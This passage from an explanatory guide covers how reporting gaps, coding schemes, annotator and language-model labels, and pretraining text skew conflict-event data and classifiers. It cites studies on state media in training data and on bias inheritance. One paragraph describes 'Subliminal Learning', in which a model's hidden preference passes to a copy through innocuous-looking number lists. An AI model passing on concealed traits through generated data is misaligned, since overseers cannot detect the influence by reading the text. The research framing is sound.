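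Weidmann proposed this comparison by size as a test for places with no military record. News of a massacre gets out with or without phones, so an effect that shrinks as attacks get deadlier probably comes from reporting. He found that pattern in the African data. Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in 2017 that the effect stayed about the same for deadlier events in their own analysis. It also remained when they added simulated events to areas without coverage, assuming that up to 25% of events there were missing. That figure may be too low, since international news missed more than 70% of lethal events in Afghanistan, but the test depends on the difference between covered and uncovered areas. The question about Africa is still open, but the answer won't change the Afghan finding that phone coverage affects which attacks make the news.

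An independent record has its own biases. Weidmann wrote in Good Authority that he trusted the military's locations, which came from GPS, and largely trusted its death totals, because the army did not compile them for the public. He was less sure of the split between civilians and insurgents, since soldiers could have recorded dead civilians as insurgents. The monitoring group could therefore use such a record to check whether the news missed an attack, but not whether the victims were civilians. Human rights groups often draw on news reports, so their records can have the same gaps as the news. For elections, observers' surveys are an alternative. In *Systematic measurement error in election violence data*, von Borzyskowski and Wahman used them to show that standard event datasets miss violence throughout the election cycle.

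If the group has no independent record, it can compare two news agencies with each other. Suppose agency A reports 60 attacks, agency B reports 50, and 30 of these are the same attacks. B reported half of the attacks that A reported. If B also reported half of all attacks, the total is twice its 50, or 100. Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan used this method, which ecologists call mark and recapture, on reports from Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. The method fails when both agencies miss the same places. If another 100 attacks took place in districts that neither agency reaches, the estimate would still be 100, which is half the true figure.

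### How a forecasting model learns reporting as violence

Suppose the group trains a model on the news counts from the two districts and uses it to forecast next year's attacks. The model will predict 60 for the district with phones and 30 for the other. If nothing changes, next year's news will report the same numbers and the model will appear perfectly accurate, though it has forecast only the number of reported attacks. The error becomes visible only when the reporting rate r changes. If a company puts up a phone mast in the second district, recorded attacks will double, and the group may warn aid agencies of an escalation that never happened.

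*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that learns solely from past conflict records, so it has no information from which to work out r. People can't work out r from the records alone either. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.59 between a country's population and its number of ACLED events. That could mean that more people are exposed to violence or that more people are there to report it.

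*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) reports that forecasting systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. Since differences in reporting between places tend to last, this success may partly come from finding places where violence gets reported. Testing the systems against the same records can't distinguish a higher risk of violence from more reporting.

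Late reports cause a different error. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded ACLED's African records every week for eleven months. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June version listed 445 events and the late December version listed 870. A model trained on complete months will therefore detect a false lull when given a recent, incomplete one. Protests entered the dataset fastest and violence against civilians was among the slowest, so the false lull is deeper for attacks on civilians than for protests.

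These delays hardly matter for studies of the past. For current monitoring, Razakason and colleagues recommend nowcasting, which uses earlier revisions to estimate how many events have yet to be added to the data. To do this, the group would have to save its own weekly copies of the data, because ACLED changes a record's timestamp whenever it edits the record.

General-purpose language models also bring skews from their pretraining. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* counts English-language articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries, and finds 0.29 for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were then given only a country's name and a date, and asked to forecast whether deaths would rise above 130% of their recent level. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted no rise in any of the 120 cases from the most-covered countries,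 and missed the five that occurred. A simple regression that used eleven figures on recent violence and no country names did better overall.

The comparison was uneven, because the regression had data on recent deaths and the language models did not. But when the prompts also included event counts for the previous three months, both models' overall scores fell. The study did not examine the models' training data, so it cannot show that thin coverage caused the errors. Llama also predicted far too many escalations, whereas thin coverage might be expected to make a model underestimate the danger.

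### Measuring overlap with known outlets

A source list shows who published a text, which may not be who wrote it. If thirty local papers print the interior ministry's press release under their own names, the list will show thirty sources. Miller and colleagues argue that partisan sources don't necessarily produce a partisan dataset, because a trained coder applies the same definition whether or not the newspaper wrote "terrorist". That protects the labels, but the classifier also takes the text as input, and "terrorist" is one of its features.

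The group can find the press release by comparing wording. A common method breaks each text into every run of five consecutive words and measures how many runs two texts share. If no run repeats within a text, the score is

similarity = shared runs / √(n₁ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two texts. Two reports with 400 runs each, 80 of them shared, score 0.2.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used this method to look for Chinese government text in the training data of language models. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, and counted a score of 0.2 or more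 as a match. People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. However, that ratio counts the matching documents by their text and the Wikipedia documents by their web address. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the average rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the copied text in the data.

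Companies rarely reveal what their commercial models were trained on, so the researchers tested whether such models had memorised the material. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each, and compared its continuation with the real one. The OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to the original for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. The test indicates that a model was probably trained on a source, but not what share of its training data came from that source.

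To test how such text affects a model, they took Llama 2 13b, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news matched to the first set by topic and date, and ordinary web text. When asked about China in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also moved the answers in that direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

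Waight and colleagues then looked for the same slant in commercial models. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

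The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the country in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese.

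Most of these models are now old. For publication, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study on the newest models available, and report that the results replicated.

### How far the training text explains the difference

Comparing languages cannot by itself show that state media caused the slant. People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English, even when nobody scripts what they write. Countries with controlled media may also differ from countries with a free press in wealth or in how much text they put online. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the 37-country result is correlational and that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

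The pretraining experiment answers part of the objection. All three sets of documents were in Chinese, and the two sets of news covered similar topics and dates, so neither language nor subject explains why scripted news had the largest effect. Scripted text can evidently change a model's answers. The same design would work for other suspect sources, such as censored encyclopedias or partisan news.

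It is harder to say how much of the slant in commercial models comes from scripted text. Llama's answers also became more favourable after training on ordinary Chinese web text, from which the researchers had removed documents that matched state media. Part of the difference between languages therefore probably reflects what people generally write in Chinese. Llama was also trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, when examples tend to have more influence, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely this resembles commercial training.

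The monitoring group can act before it knows the cause. If it uses one model for reports in several languages, it should ask the model a sample of its questions in each language and check whether the answers agree.

### Asking who could not publish

Matching or counting texts cannot detect reports that nobody was able to publish. Miller and colleagues give Eritrea and North Korea as examples of states that suppress journalism, and note that partisan outlets elsewhere may leave out violence by their own side. Even where the press is free, reporters can have trouble reaching events, because armed groups that control an area often admit only observers they consider loyal.

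Prompt reporting can be misleading where journalists censor themselves. Razakason and colleagues found, as they expected, that events appeared in ACLED sooner in countries where the government censored the media less. But events also appeared sooner where journalists censored themselves more. One explanation they offer is that these journalists drop sensitive stories altogether, while freer journalists publish them late, after checking them. A country's records may thus arrive quickly and need few additions even though the worst events are missing from them.

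Money also affects which texts a model is trained on. Waight and colleagues observe that state outlets often keep their articles free, while independent newspapers have put theirs behind paywalls or gone to court to keep them out of training data. A builder who collects whatever is free online will therefore collect too much of the state's version of events.

For each region and month, the group can note which outlets had someone there, who controlled the roads, whether phones and the internet worked, and whether its sources publish in the languages people there speak. If nobody could have reported an attack, the group should enter the month as unknown, because a zero would teach a model that the region was peaceful. Adding more international outlets will add little new information, since Miller and colleagues expect them to supply more reports of the same major events. Local outlets cover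 smaller events, but the group would have to check who owns them and whether the state controls them.

### When the skew is not in the sources

Even a thorough check of the sources may not explain a skewed output. For *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the Uppsala programme's records. They asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, 50 times in each side's language. On average, its figures were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

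Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports of the same strikes to check whether GPT-3.5 had copied exaggerated death tolls from the Arabic press. The tolls in those reports matched the Uppsala figures, while GPT-3.5's were well above them in both Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers think the model could not connect a date and place with the right strike, and gave figures from better-known attacks or running totals for a whole conflict.

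The Turkish press did have a gap in its coverage, since the researchers could find a Turkish article giving a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. When asked in Turkish, the model often denied that a strike had happened or described something else, such as the 2021 killing of 13 Turkish captives by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group. The lack of reports seems to have led the model to substitute a different event, in which the victims were Turkish.

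The news database had no Hebrew or Kurdish papers, so Steinert and Kazenwadel could not compare the press on both sides of either conflict. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, but a smaller check with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict showed differences in the same direction.

Adding more Arabic newspapers like these to the training data would probably not have corrected the Arabic figures, because the articles already contained the right numbers. Before the monitoring group replaces a source, it should take a sample of skewed outputs and check what the source texts say about the same events. If the texts are right and the outputs are wrong, giving the model the relevant report along with each question will probably work better than changing the mix of sources.

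## Checking the categories and the labels

Choosing better sources improves the texts in the training data but not their labels, which depend on the categories in the scheme and on the people or models that chose among them.

A classifier can only output the categories in its scheme and can only learn from events that the scheme's makers decided to record. The Uppsala programme, UCDP, records an incident only if an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. If soldiers burn down a village and everyone escapes, the attack isn't in the data. CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), the scheme behind GDELT, covers much more than violence, from apologies to embargoes. Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* explains that the scheme's makers designed it to study mediation and oriented it towards relations between states. A group that uses it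 to monitor violence inside a country therefore gets fine distinctions in areas where it doesn't need them.

### One report under two schemes

Schrodt and Yilmaz (2007), in *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook*, illustrate one of their codes with a news sentence from Egypt. According to security sources, police opened fire to disperse fundamentalist demonstrators, killing one person and arresting 12. The sentence doesn't mention whether the demonstrators were violent. Here is where it belongs under CAMEO and under the current rules of ACLED:

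| | Category | Subcategory | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | Fight | Fight with small arms and light weapons | "Attack using small arms and light weapons" |
| ACLED, if the crowd was peaceful | Protests | Excessive force against protesters | Peaceful protesters "are targeted with lethal violence" or seriously injured |
| ACLED, if the crowd was violent | Riots | Violent demonstration | "demonstrators engage in violence and/or destructive activity" |

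CAMEO also has a code for repression, which covers the suppression of dissent "through crowd control tactics, arrests, etc." Schrodt and Yilmaz illustrate that code with riot police using tear gas. They put the Egyptian shooting under "Fight" because the police used guns. A gun battle between Serb forces and ethnic Albanians has the same code. A model trained on such labels would learn to treat police who shoot demonstrators as one side in a battle.

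Under ACLED's rules, the label depends on how the crowd behaved. The reporter didn't describe this and quoted only people who work for the state. A coder who assumes the crowd was rioting also changes the field that marks events in which civilians were the main or only target. These events include shootings of peaceful protesters but usually not shootings of rioters.

ACLED reserves the type "violence against civilians" for attacks that happen outside protests, riots, battles and explosions. If a monitoring group publishes totals for ACLED's six event types, this rule can skew its figures even if no coder makes a mistake. Suppose the army and the rebels each attack unarmed people 100 times, and 40 of the army's attacks but 5 of the rebels' are shootings at peaceful demonstrations. The published totals for violence against civilians will be 60 for the army and 95 for the rebels. The group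 can avoid this by using ACLED's separate mark for targeted civilians, both to count attacks and to train its classifier.

### Mixed events and missing facts

ACLED gives each event a single type, using a fixed order of precedence to avoid counting the same violence twice. It counts an air strike during a ground battle as part of the battle, and a peaceful march that ends in clashes with the police as a riot. When civilians die in the crossfire of a battle, ACLED includes them in the battle's death toll and mentions them in a note, but it doesn't create a separate event or mark the battle as targeting civilians.

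A model trained only on event types would therefore learn to label a report of dead villagers as a battle if there was fighting nearby. A general-purpose language model that doesn't know the rule might well label the same report as violence against civilians. This could explain part of the leaning that Muki and Owolabi found, although they did not test it. Applying the rule also takes judgement. If militants kidnap civilians after a shootout with the police, ACLED records two events, so the coder has to decide whether the violence against civilians was separate from the fighting.

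The alternative is to let a text have several labels. *ConfliBERT* (Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on texts about conflict that can mark every type of event in a report. The monitoring group could do the same by asking a yes-or-no question for each category, storing all the answers and applying an order of precedence only when it tallies them. If the order turned out to hide something, the group could change it without relabelling any texts.

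Record formats cause a different problem when facts are missing. Most event datasets record "who did what to whom", and Olsen, Simon and colleagues (2024) note in *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* that machine-coded schemes usually require at least a source, meaning the actor, and a target. But nobody may know who planted a roadside bomb. Schrodt and Yilmaz dealt with this by entering the place as the source, as in their example of a bomb near the Iraqi town of Samarra that killed an American soldier. Anyone who adds up the records by country could then count that bomb as an attack by Iraq on the United States.

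ACLED labels attackers it cannot identify "Unidentified Armed Group", which is more honest than guessing who they are. But it classes these groups with political militias, because it believes that many of them hide their identity on purpose and serve members of an elite. That may be right in general, but a table of attacks by type of actor will then count every unattributed killing as the work of a militia. A model trained to predict the type of actor will learn to make the same assumption.

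A dataset can also record missing information as a number. If a report doesn't mention deaths, or mentions only "casualties", ACLED records 0 deaths. A model trained to estimate deaths from such records would learn to predict no deaths for attacks that were reported in little detail.

The category a coder chooses sometimes depends on their opinion of the actor. When state forces detain someone, ACLED treats it as an arrest if the forces followed the normal judicial process and as an abduction if they didn't. Abductions count as violence against civilians, while arrests count as "strategic developments" and are recorded only if they are politically significant. A coder who trusts the police will therefore record some abductions as arrests or leave them out of the data.

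Schemes also change. ACLED's *Definitions of Political Violence 2015* listed nine types of event, and there are now six types with 25 subtypes. Schrodt and Yilmaz's codebook uses a sentence about Palestinian gunmen attacking an Israeli village as an example of conventional military force. In an undated web version, Parus Analytics' *18: Assault*, the same sentence illustrates unconventional violence, the category for terrorist attacks. Definitions can differ even when the code numbers match, as in GDELT Cloud, which keeps CAMEO's numbers and labels but writes its own definitions. If the monitoring group merges labels made under different versions, its classifier will learn a mixture of their rules. The group should therefore record which version of the scheme each label came from.

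### The person categories of ImageNet

The best-known case of a harmful category scheme comes from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs first published in 2009. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. WordNet's nouns for people include "hypocrite", "loser" and "kleptomaniac", so ImageNet had categories for those too. Its builders collected pictures from the web with search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each one fitted its category.

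In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put a program called ImageNet Roulette online. It applied ImageNet's person categories to photographs that visitors uploaded, and some visitors got racist or insulting labels. ImageNet's own team had been reviewing the categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues reported in 2020 that 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories were offensive or sensitive, and the team removed them along with about 600,000 pictures. The team judged only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories easy to recognise in a picture.

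That last figure matters most for anyone designing a scheme. A photograph can't show that someone is a hypocrite, so a worker who has to match pictures to the word will probably go by stereotypes. The fault was in the list, so more careful workers would not have helped. A scheme for conflict reports has the same fault if it requires coders to enter a motive, such as ethnic hatred, that the reports seldom state.

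### Who labelled the texts

Even when the categories are sound, labels reflect the people who assign them. The most influential evidence comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined several widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or harmless. Tweets with features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, were more likely to be labelled hateful or offensive. Models trained on these collections learned the link, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in the dialect or the writers had identified themselves as African American.

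*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a worse result from the same study, in which a classifier wrongly marked as offensive up to 46% of the dialect tweets that human coders had accepted as inoffensive. The same classifier's false alarm rate was 9% on tweets closer to white Americans' usage. Both rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, so they exclude any inoffensive tweets that the coders themselves had wrongly marked.

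Sap and colleagues then ran a labelling experiment in which they asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its probable dialect, or a prompt to think about the writer's likely race. Workers who saw the dialect or the prompt were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive.

Workers stop giving the original labels once they know the context, and *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* concludes from this that those labels were wrong. But workers who know that a study concerns race may hold back to avoid seeming prejudiced, in which case they would also excuse tweets that really are insults. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns of the opposite risk, that mentioning race can reinforce the workers' own biases. People who speak the dialect would be better judges than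 either group of workers, but *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that non-speakers are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of crowd workers.

The same bias appears in classifiers trained on different sets of labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five labelled Twitter datasets in 2019, and the classifiers for all five datasets marked tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard English.

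Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, as does unfamiliarity with a dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured people's racist beliefs on a scale and had them rate texts for toxicity. Those who scored high tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. The study also tested Perspective, a popular system for scoring toxic comments, and found that its scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of these high scorers.

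Hiring experts may not remove bias from the labels. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites earlier work that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers, and therefore recommended better training for both.

A training set can also be politically slanted. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) built left-wing, right-wing and politically neutral training sets and compared the classifiers trained on them. Political bias in the data made the classifiers worse at recognising hate speech. They also used an explainable model, one that shows which features drive its output, to make the bias in the training data visible.

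This kind of slant can arise even when every label is correct. Suppose the monitoring group collects its examples of riots from the state broadcaster and its examples of peaceful protests from rallies that support the government. Even with correct labels, the classifier would learn that opposition slogans indicate a riot. Relabelling would not fix this, so the group should also check where the examples in each category came from.

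### Majority votes and the question of a true label

Builders often have several people label each item and keep the majority's choice. This removes individual mistakes, but it also removes any view that only a minority of them hold.

Suppose soldiers burn empty houses in a border region, and the codebook doesn't settle whether that is an attack on civilians. Nine in ten coders from the region would mark it as one, but only two in ten coders from the capital, and 80% of the group's coders come from the capital. The share of all coders who would mark such a report is

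q = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

If three coders drawn at random label each report, and each has a chance q of marking it, the chance that at least two mark it is 3q² − 2q³, or 27%. With eleven coders, the chance that a majority mark it is 13%. Hiring more people from the same pool therefore makes the regional view rarer in the final labels.

The group could instead keep every coder's label and train on the share of coders who marked each report. The model's output for these reports would then approach 34%. If the group gave the two sets of coders equal weight, the output would approach 55%. Which figure is right depends on whose judgement should count, and no calculation can determine that.

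Some researchers doubt that a right answer exists. *Annotators with Attitudes* treats toxicity as inherently subjective. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) apply a similar view to political texts in general. Drawing on Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis who held that readers bring meaning to a text, they argue that some texts have no true label to recover. Olsen and colleagues describe event data differently. They write that for a political scientist a news article is only a clue to what happened, which implies that the question has an answer even if the article doesn't contain it.

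Both views apply to the monitoring group's work. When coders disagree, the group needs to find out whether they disagree about a fact or a definition. Another witness or a photograph might establish whether a dead man was armed, but more reporting won't settle whether burning an empty house is an attack on civilians, because that is a matter of definition.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much a better definition can achieve. They took classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and labelled them independently with the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

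α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for rare categories. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 reports, and each marks 10 reports as attacks. By chance they would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of reports, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. In one of the 14 tasks, the researchers agreed on 90% of labels, but alpha was only 0.37.

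Agreement between the labellers, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. Recognising discussion of an adversary's domestic politics had an alpha of about 0.27. The labellers wrote clearer definitions for that task and added rules for mixed cases. When they labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Much of the disagreement had come from the instructions, although some of the rise may reflect practice, since they had seen the texts before.

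Agreement can rise without the labels becoming more accurate. For example, a rule to answer "no" in every unclear case would raise agreement but hide real attacks. Nakamura and colleagues recommend marking the cases that remain ambiguous and reporting a range. If 20 reports clearly describe attacks and 10 others are ambiguous, they would publish a figure of 20 to 30.

### Labels made by language models

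Many groups now use language models for labelling. Nakamura and colleagues gave the same texts and instructions to 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. In the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among the three researchers and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between models and researchers, excluding the oldest model. In the seven harder tasks, the corresponding figures were 0.28 and 0.29 to 0.44. The models also had more trouble with texts that the researchers disagreed on. In the easier tasks, the models matched a researcher's label on 89% of texts where the other two researchers agreed, and on 66% of texts where those two differed.

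The human benchmark was fairly low. The three researchers had no training or practice in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not either. A trained team would probably agree more. Still, the models consistently agreed with the researchers more than crowd workers did. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person should not automatically be treated as the model's error.

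In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) got less reassuring results with older models. They combined four models with five versions of the instructions to make 20 automatic coders, and had these label YouTube replies that people had already labelled. On one task, deciding whether a reply was rational, most of the automatic coders matched the human label about 85% of the time.

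To test whether the remaining errors were random, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated 20 coders that were as accurate as the models but made independent errors. In this simulation, at least 13 of the 20 coders gave the human label for nearly every reply. At least 13 of the 20 real models did so for only about 80% of replies. All 20 models matched the human label on about 20% of replies, whereas independent errors would produce this on only about 4% (0.85²⁰). The best-fitting simulation started from the models' most common answer and added random errors. So outside a core of easy replies, the models agreed with one another more than with the human coders.

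Researchers tend to pick the model with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. Stolwijk and colleagues compared replies to satirical and ordinary news videos and found that, across all the concepts in their study, models with higher F1 scores showed no less bias in this comparison. For rationality, these models were more biased.

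These two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a rate of agreement doesn't measure the direction of the errors. Suppose one coder has labelled 100 reports correctly. A second coder labels the same reports but misses five attacks by the army and five by rebels, each in a different report. A model misses ten attacks by the army, also in ten different reports. Both agree with the first coder on 90% of the reports, but only the model's errors make the army look better than the rebels.

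It is unclear whether the models' shared answers in Stolwijk and colleagues' study were errors or better readings than the human ones. The researchers point out that random noise in the human labels can't explain why bias rose with the F1 score, since both measures used those labels. But the human labels could still be consistently slanted. Settling the question would take evidence beyond the human labels and the models' answers.

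When a group trains its own classifier on a model's labels, the model replaces the human coder in the label-bias formula, and the classifier learns the model's errors as it would a person's. Model labels are cheap enough to produce a very large training set, but adding more of them only repeats the same errors.

Some builders go further and have a model write the training texts as well. Suppose the group asks for 500 invented reports of attacks on civilians, and the model casts rebels as the attackers in 400 of them. Every label is correct, but the classifier will learn that attackers are usually rebels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of real and model-written data, covering six types of bias and ten tasks. The models inherited bias, but its effects differed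 between tasks, so a builder can't tell how much harm model-written text will do from its share of the data alone.

Reading the synthetic texts may not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A preference for owls is very different from a political slant, but the result is a good reason not to fine-tune a model on text generated by another model with the same base.

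### Checks on labels and codebooks

The group can test whether the actor's identity affects the labels by having people relabel a sample without knowing who the actor was. It would draw 200 reports about state forces and 200 about rebels, remove the earlier labels and the outlets' names, and replace each actor's name with "an armed group". At the recorded rates from the earlier example, the original coders would have marked about 48 of the state reports and 72 of the rebel reports. If the new coders miss a tenth of the 80 or so real attacks in each set, they will mark about 72 in both.

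The new coders might be stricter, so the group should show the names to a randomly chosen half of them, much as Sap and colleagues did with dialect. If only the coders who see the names reproduce the gap, the names are causing it.

If the gap appears in both halves, the text itself may be the cause. A phrase like "terrorists neutralised near the barracks" reveals the actor and also repeats the army's account of who the victims were. For a smaller sample, the group could give the coders other evidence about the same events, such as human rights reports. The test also can't cover categories whose definitions depend on the actor, such as ACLED's separate categories for arrests and abductions.

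Comparing agreement within and between sets of coders helps to separate unclear rules from differences of outlook. The group would have several coders from the capital and several from the border region label the same reports, then calculate alpha within each set and across both. If alpha is low everywhere, the instructions are probably unclear. If it is high within each set but low across them, the coders understand the task but judge differently, and a majority vote will only reflect which set is larger. The group would also compare how often each set marks attacks by each actor, because the two sets can agree and still share a bias.

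This requires keeping a record of who assigned each label. The results of *Annotators with Attitudes* suggest asking coders about their beliefs as well as their origin, but in a country at war, a file of their political opinions could endanger them. An anonymous questionnaire linked to a coder number is safer, and for a small team it may be better not to collect the information.

The group should test the codebook on borderline cases before anyone labels thousands of reports. It might write thirty short ones, such as police firing on a crowd, villagers killed in crossfire, a bomb that nobody claims, or an off-duty soldier shot at home, whom ACLED counts as a civilian. Each case should have a second version that swaps the army and the rebels. If the label changes with the actor for no reason stated in the codebook, either the rule or the coder needs correcting.

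Language models can help find more such cases. Nakamura and colleagues recommend giving the draft codebook to several models and having people review the texts on which the models differ, since people tend to disagree about those texts too. But where the models share a bias, as in Stolwijk and colleagues' study, they will agree on the wrong label and nobody will review the text. The group should therefore also review some reports at random. It should retest its models whenever it revises the codebook. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, the clearer instructions improved agreement for most of the recent models, but two of the smaller ones did worse with the longer instructions.

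Once a revised rule works on new cases, the group has to relabel the old training items with it. If the group applies the rule only to new reports, the classifier will still learn the old rule from the old ones, and it will stay biased about any region that supplied most of them.

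## Checking a pretrained model before building on it

The monitoring group's classifier can still be biased even if every label in its training set is now correct. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model whose parameters reflect billions of words the group did not choose, and it changes those parameters only as much as is needed to fit a few thousand labelled reports.

A very simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, and words that often occurred near descriptions of killing during pretraining have high numbers. From correctly labelled reports, the classifier learns

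ln(P / (1 − P)) = −3 + 4n

where P is the probability that a report describes an attack on civilians and n is the highest number of any word in it. "Massacre" has the number 1.5, so a report containing it scores 95%. The pretraining text mostly mentioned northerners in stories about killings and southerners in stories about farming, so "northerners" has 0.5 and "southerners" has 0.1. Neither word occurs in the labelled reports. A new report that some northerners have arrived at a market scores 27%, and the same report about southerners scores 7%.

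In the earlier "barracks" example, embeddings spread a coder's error to a new word. Here the skew comes from the embeddings themselves, even though the coders made no error. Training on labelled reports about peaceful northerners could correct it, but the group would have to know which of the tens of thousands of words in a real vocabulary need such reports. It therefore makes sense to test a pretrained model before building on it.

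### Following a bias to the end task

Two older experiments changed only the pretraining text and measured the effect on the finished classifiers. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared embeddings trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia that most people in mainland China use instead. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, and its rules allow only government media as sources for sensitive pages. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement of 1989, the site returned an error. Builders still have a practical reason to use Baidu Baike, because in 2019 it had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia.

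For each concept, such as elections or surveillance, Yang and Roberts measured whether its words lay closer to positive words such as "stability" or to negative ones such as "chaos". The two sets of embeddings differed significantly, largely as the researchers had expected. Democratic ideas lay closer to negative words in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the other set, and the Communist Party lay closer to positive ones. They then trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled training data each time and changing only the embeddings. The classifiers' results differed significantly for headlines that mentioned democracy, elections, collective action, the Party or historical events.

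The two encyclopedias also differ in size, authors and subject matter, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from censorship. This hardly matters to a builder, because choosing which set of embeddings to download, which looks like a purely technical decision, changed the results on political news.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) controlled the text more closely. They collected six sets of similar size, three from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums, and removed potentially hateful posts. They then continued pretraining RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on each set. They measured its political leaning with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social and an economic score between −10 and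 10. Text from left-leaning forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, news moved the social score by 0.64, compared with 1.60 for Reddit.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled data and settings for each. Overall performance was about the same, but the models made different errors. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech against white people and men. In the misinformation task, each side's models were more likely to flag false claims from the other side's media.

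The smaller of the two hate-speech training sets contained more than 76,000 items, far more than the monitoring group will ever label, yet the differences remained after training on it. Comparing only overall scores would not have revealed them.

### Association tests

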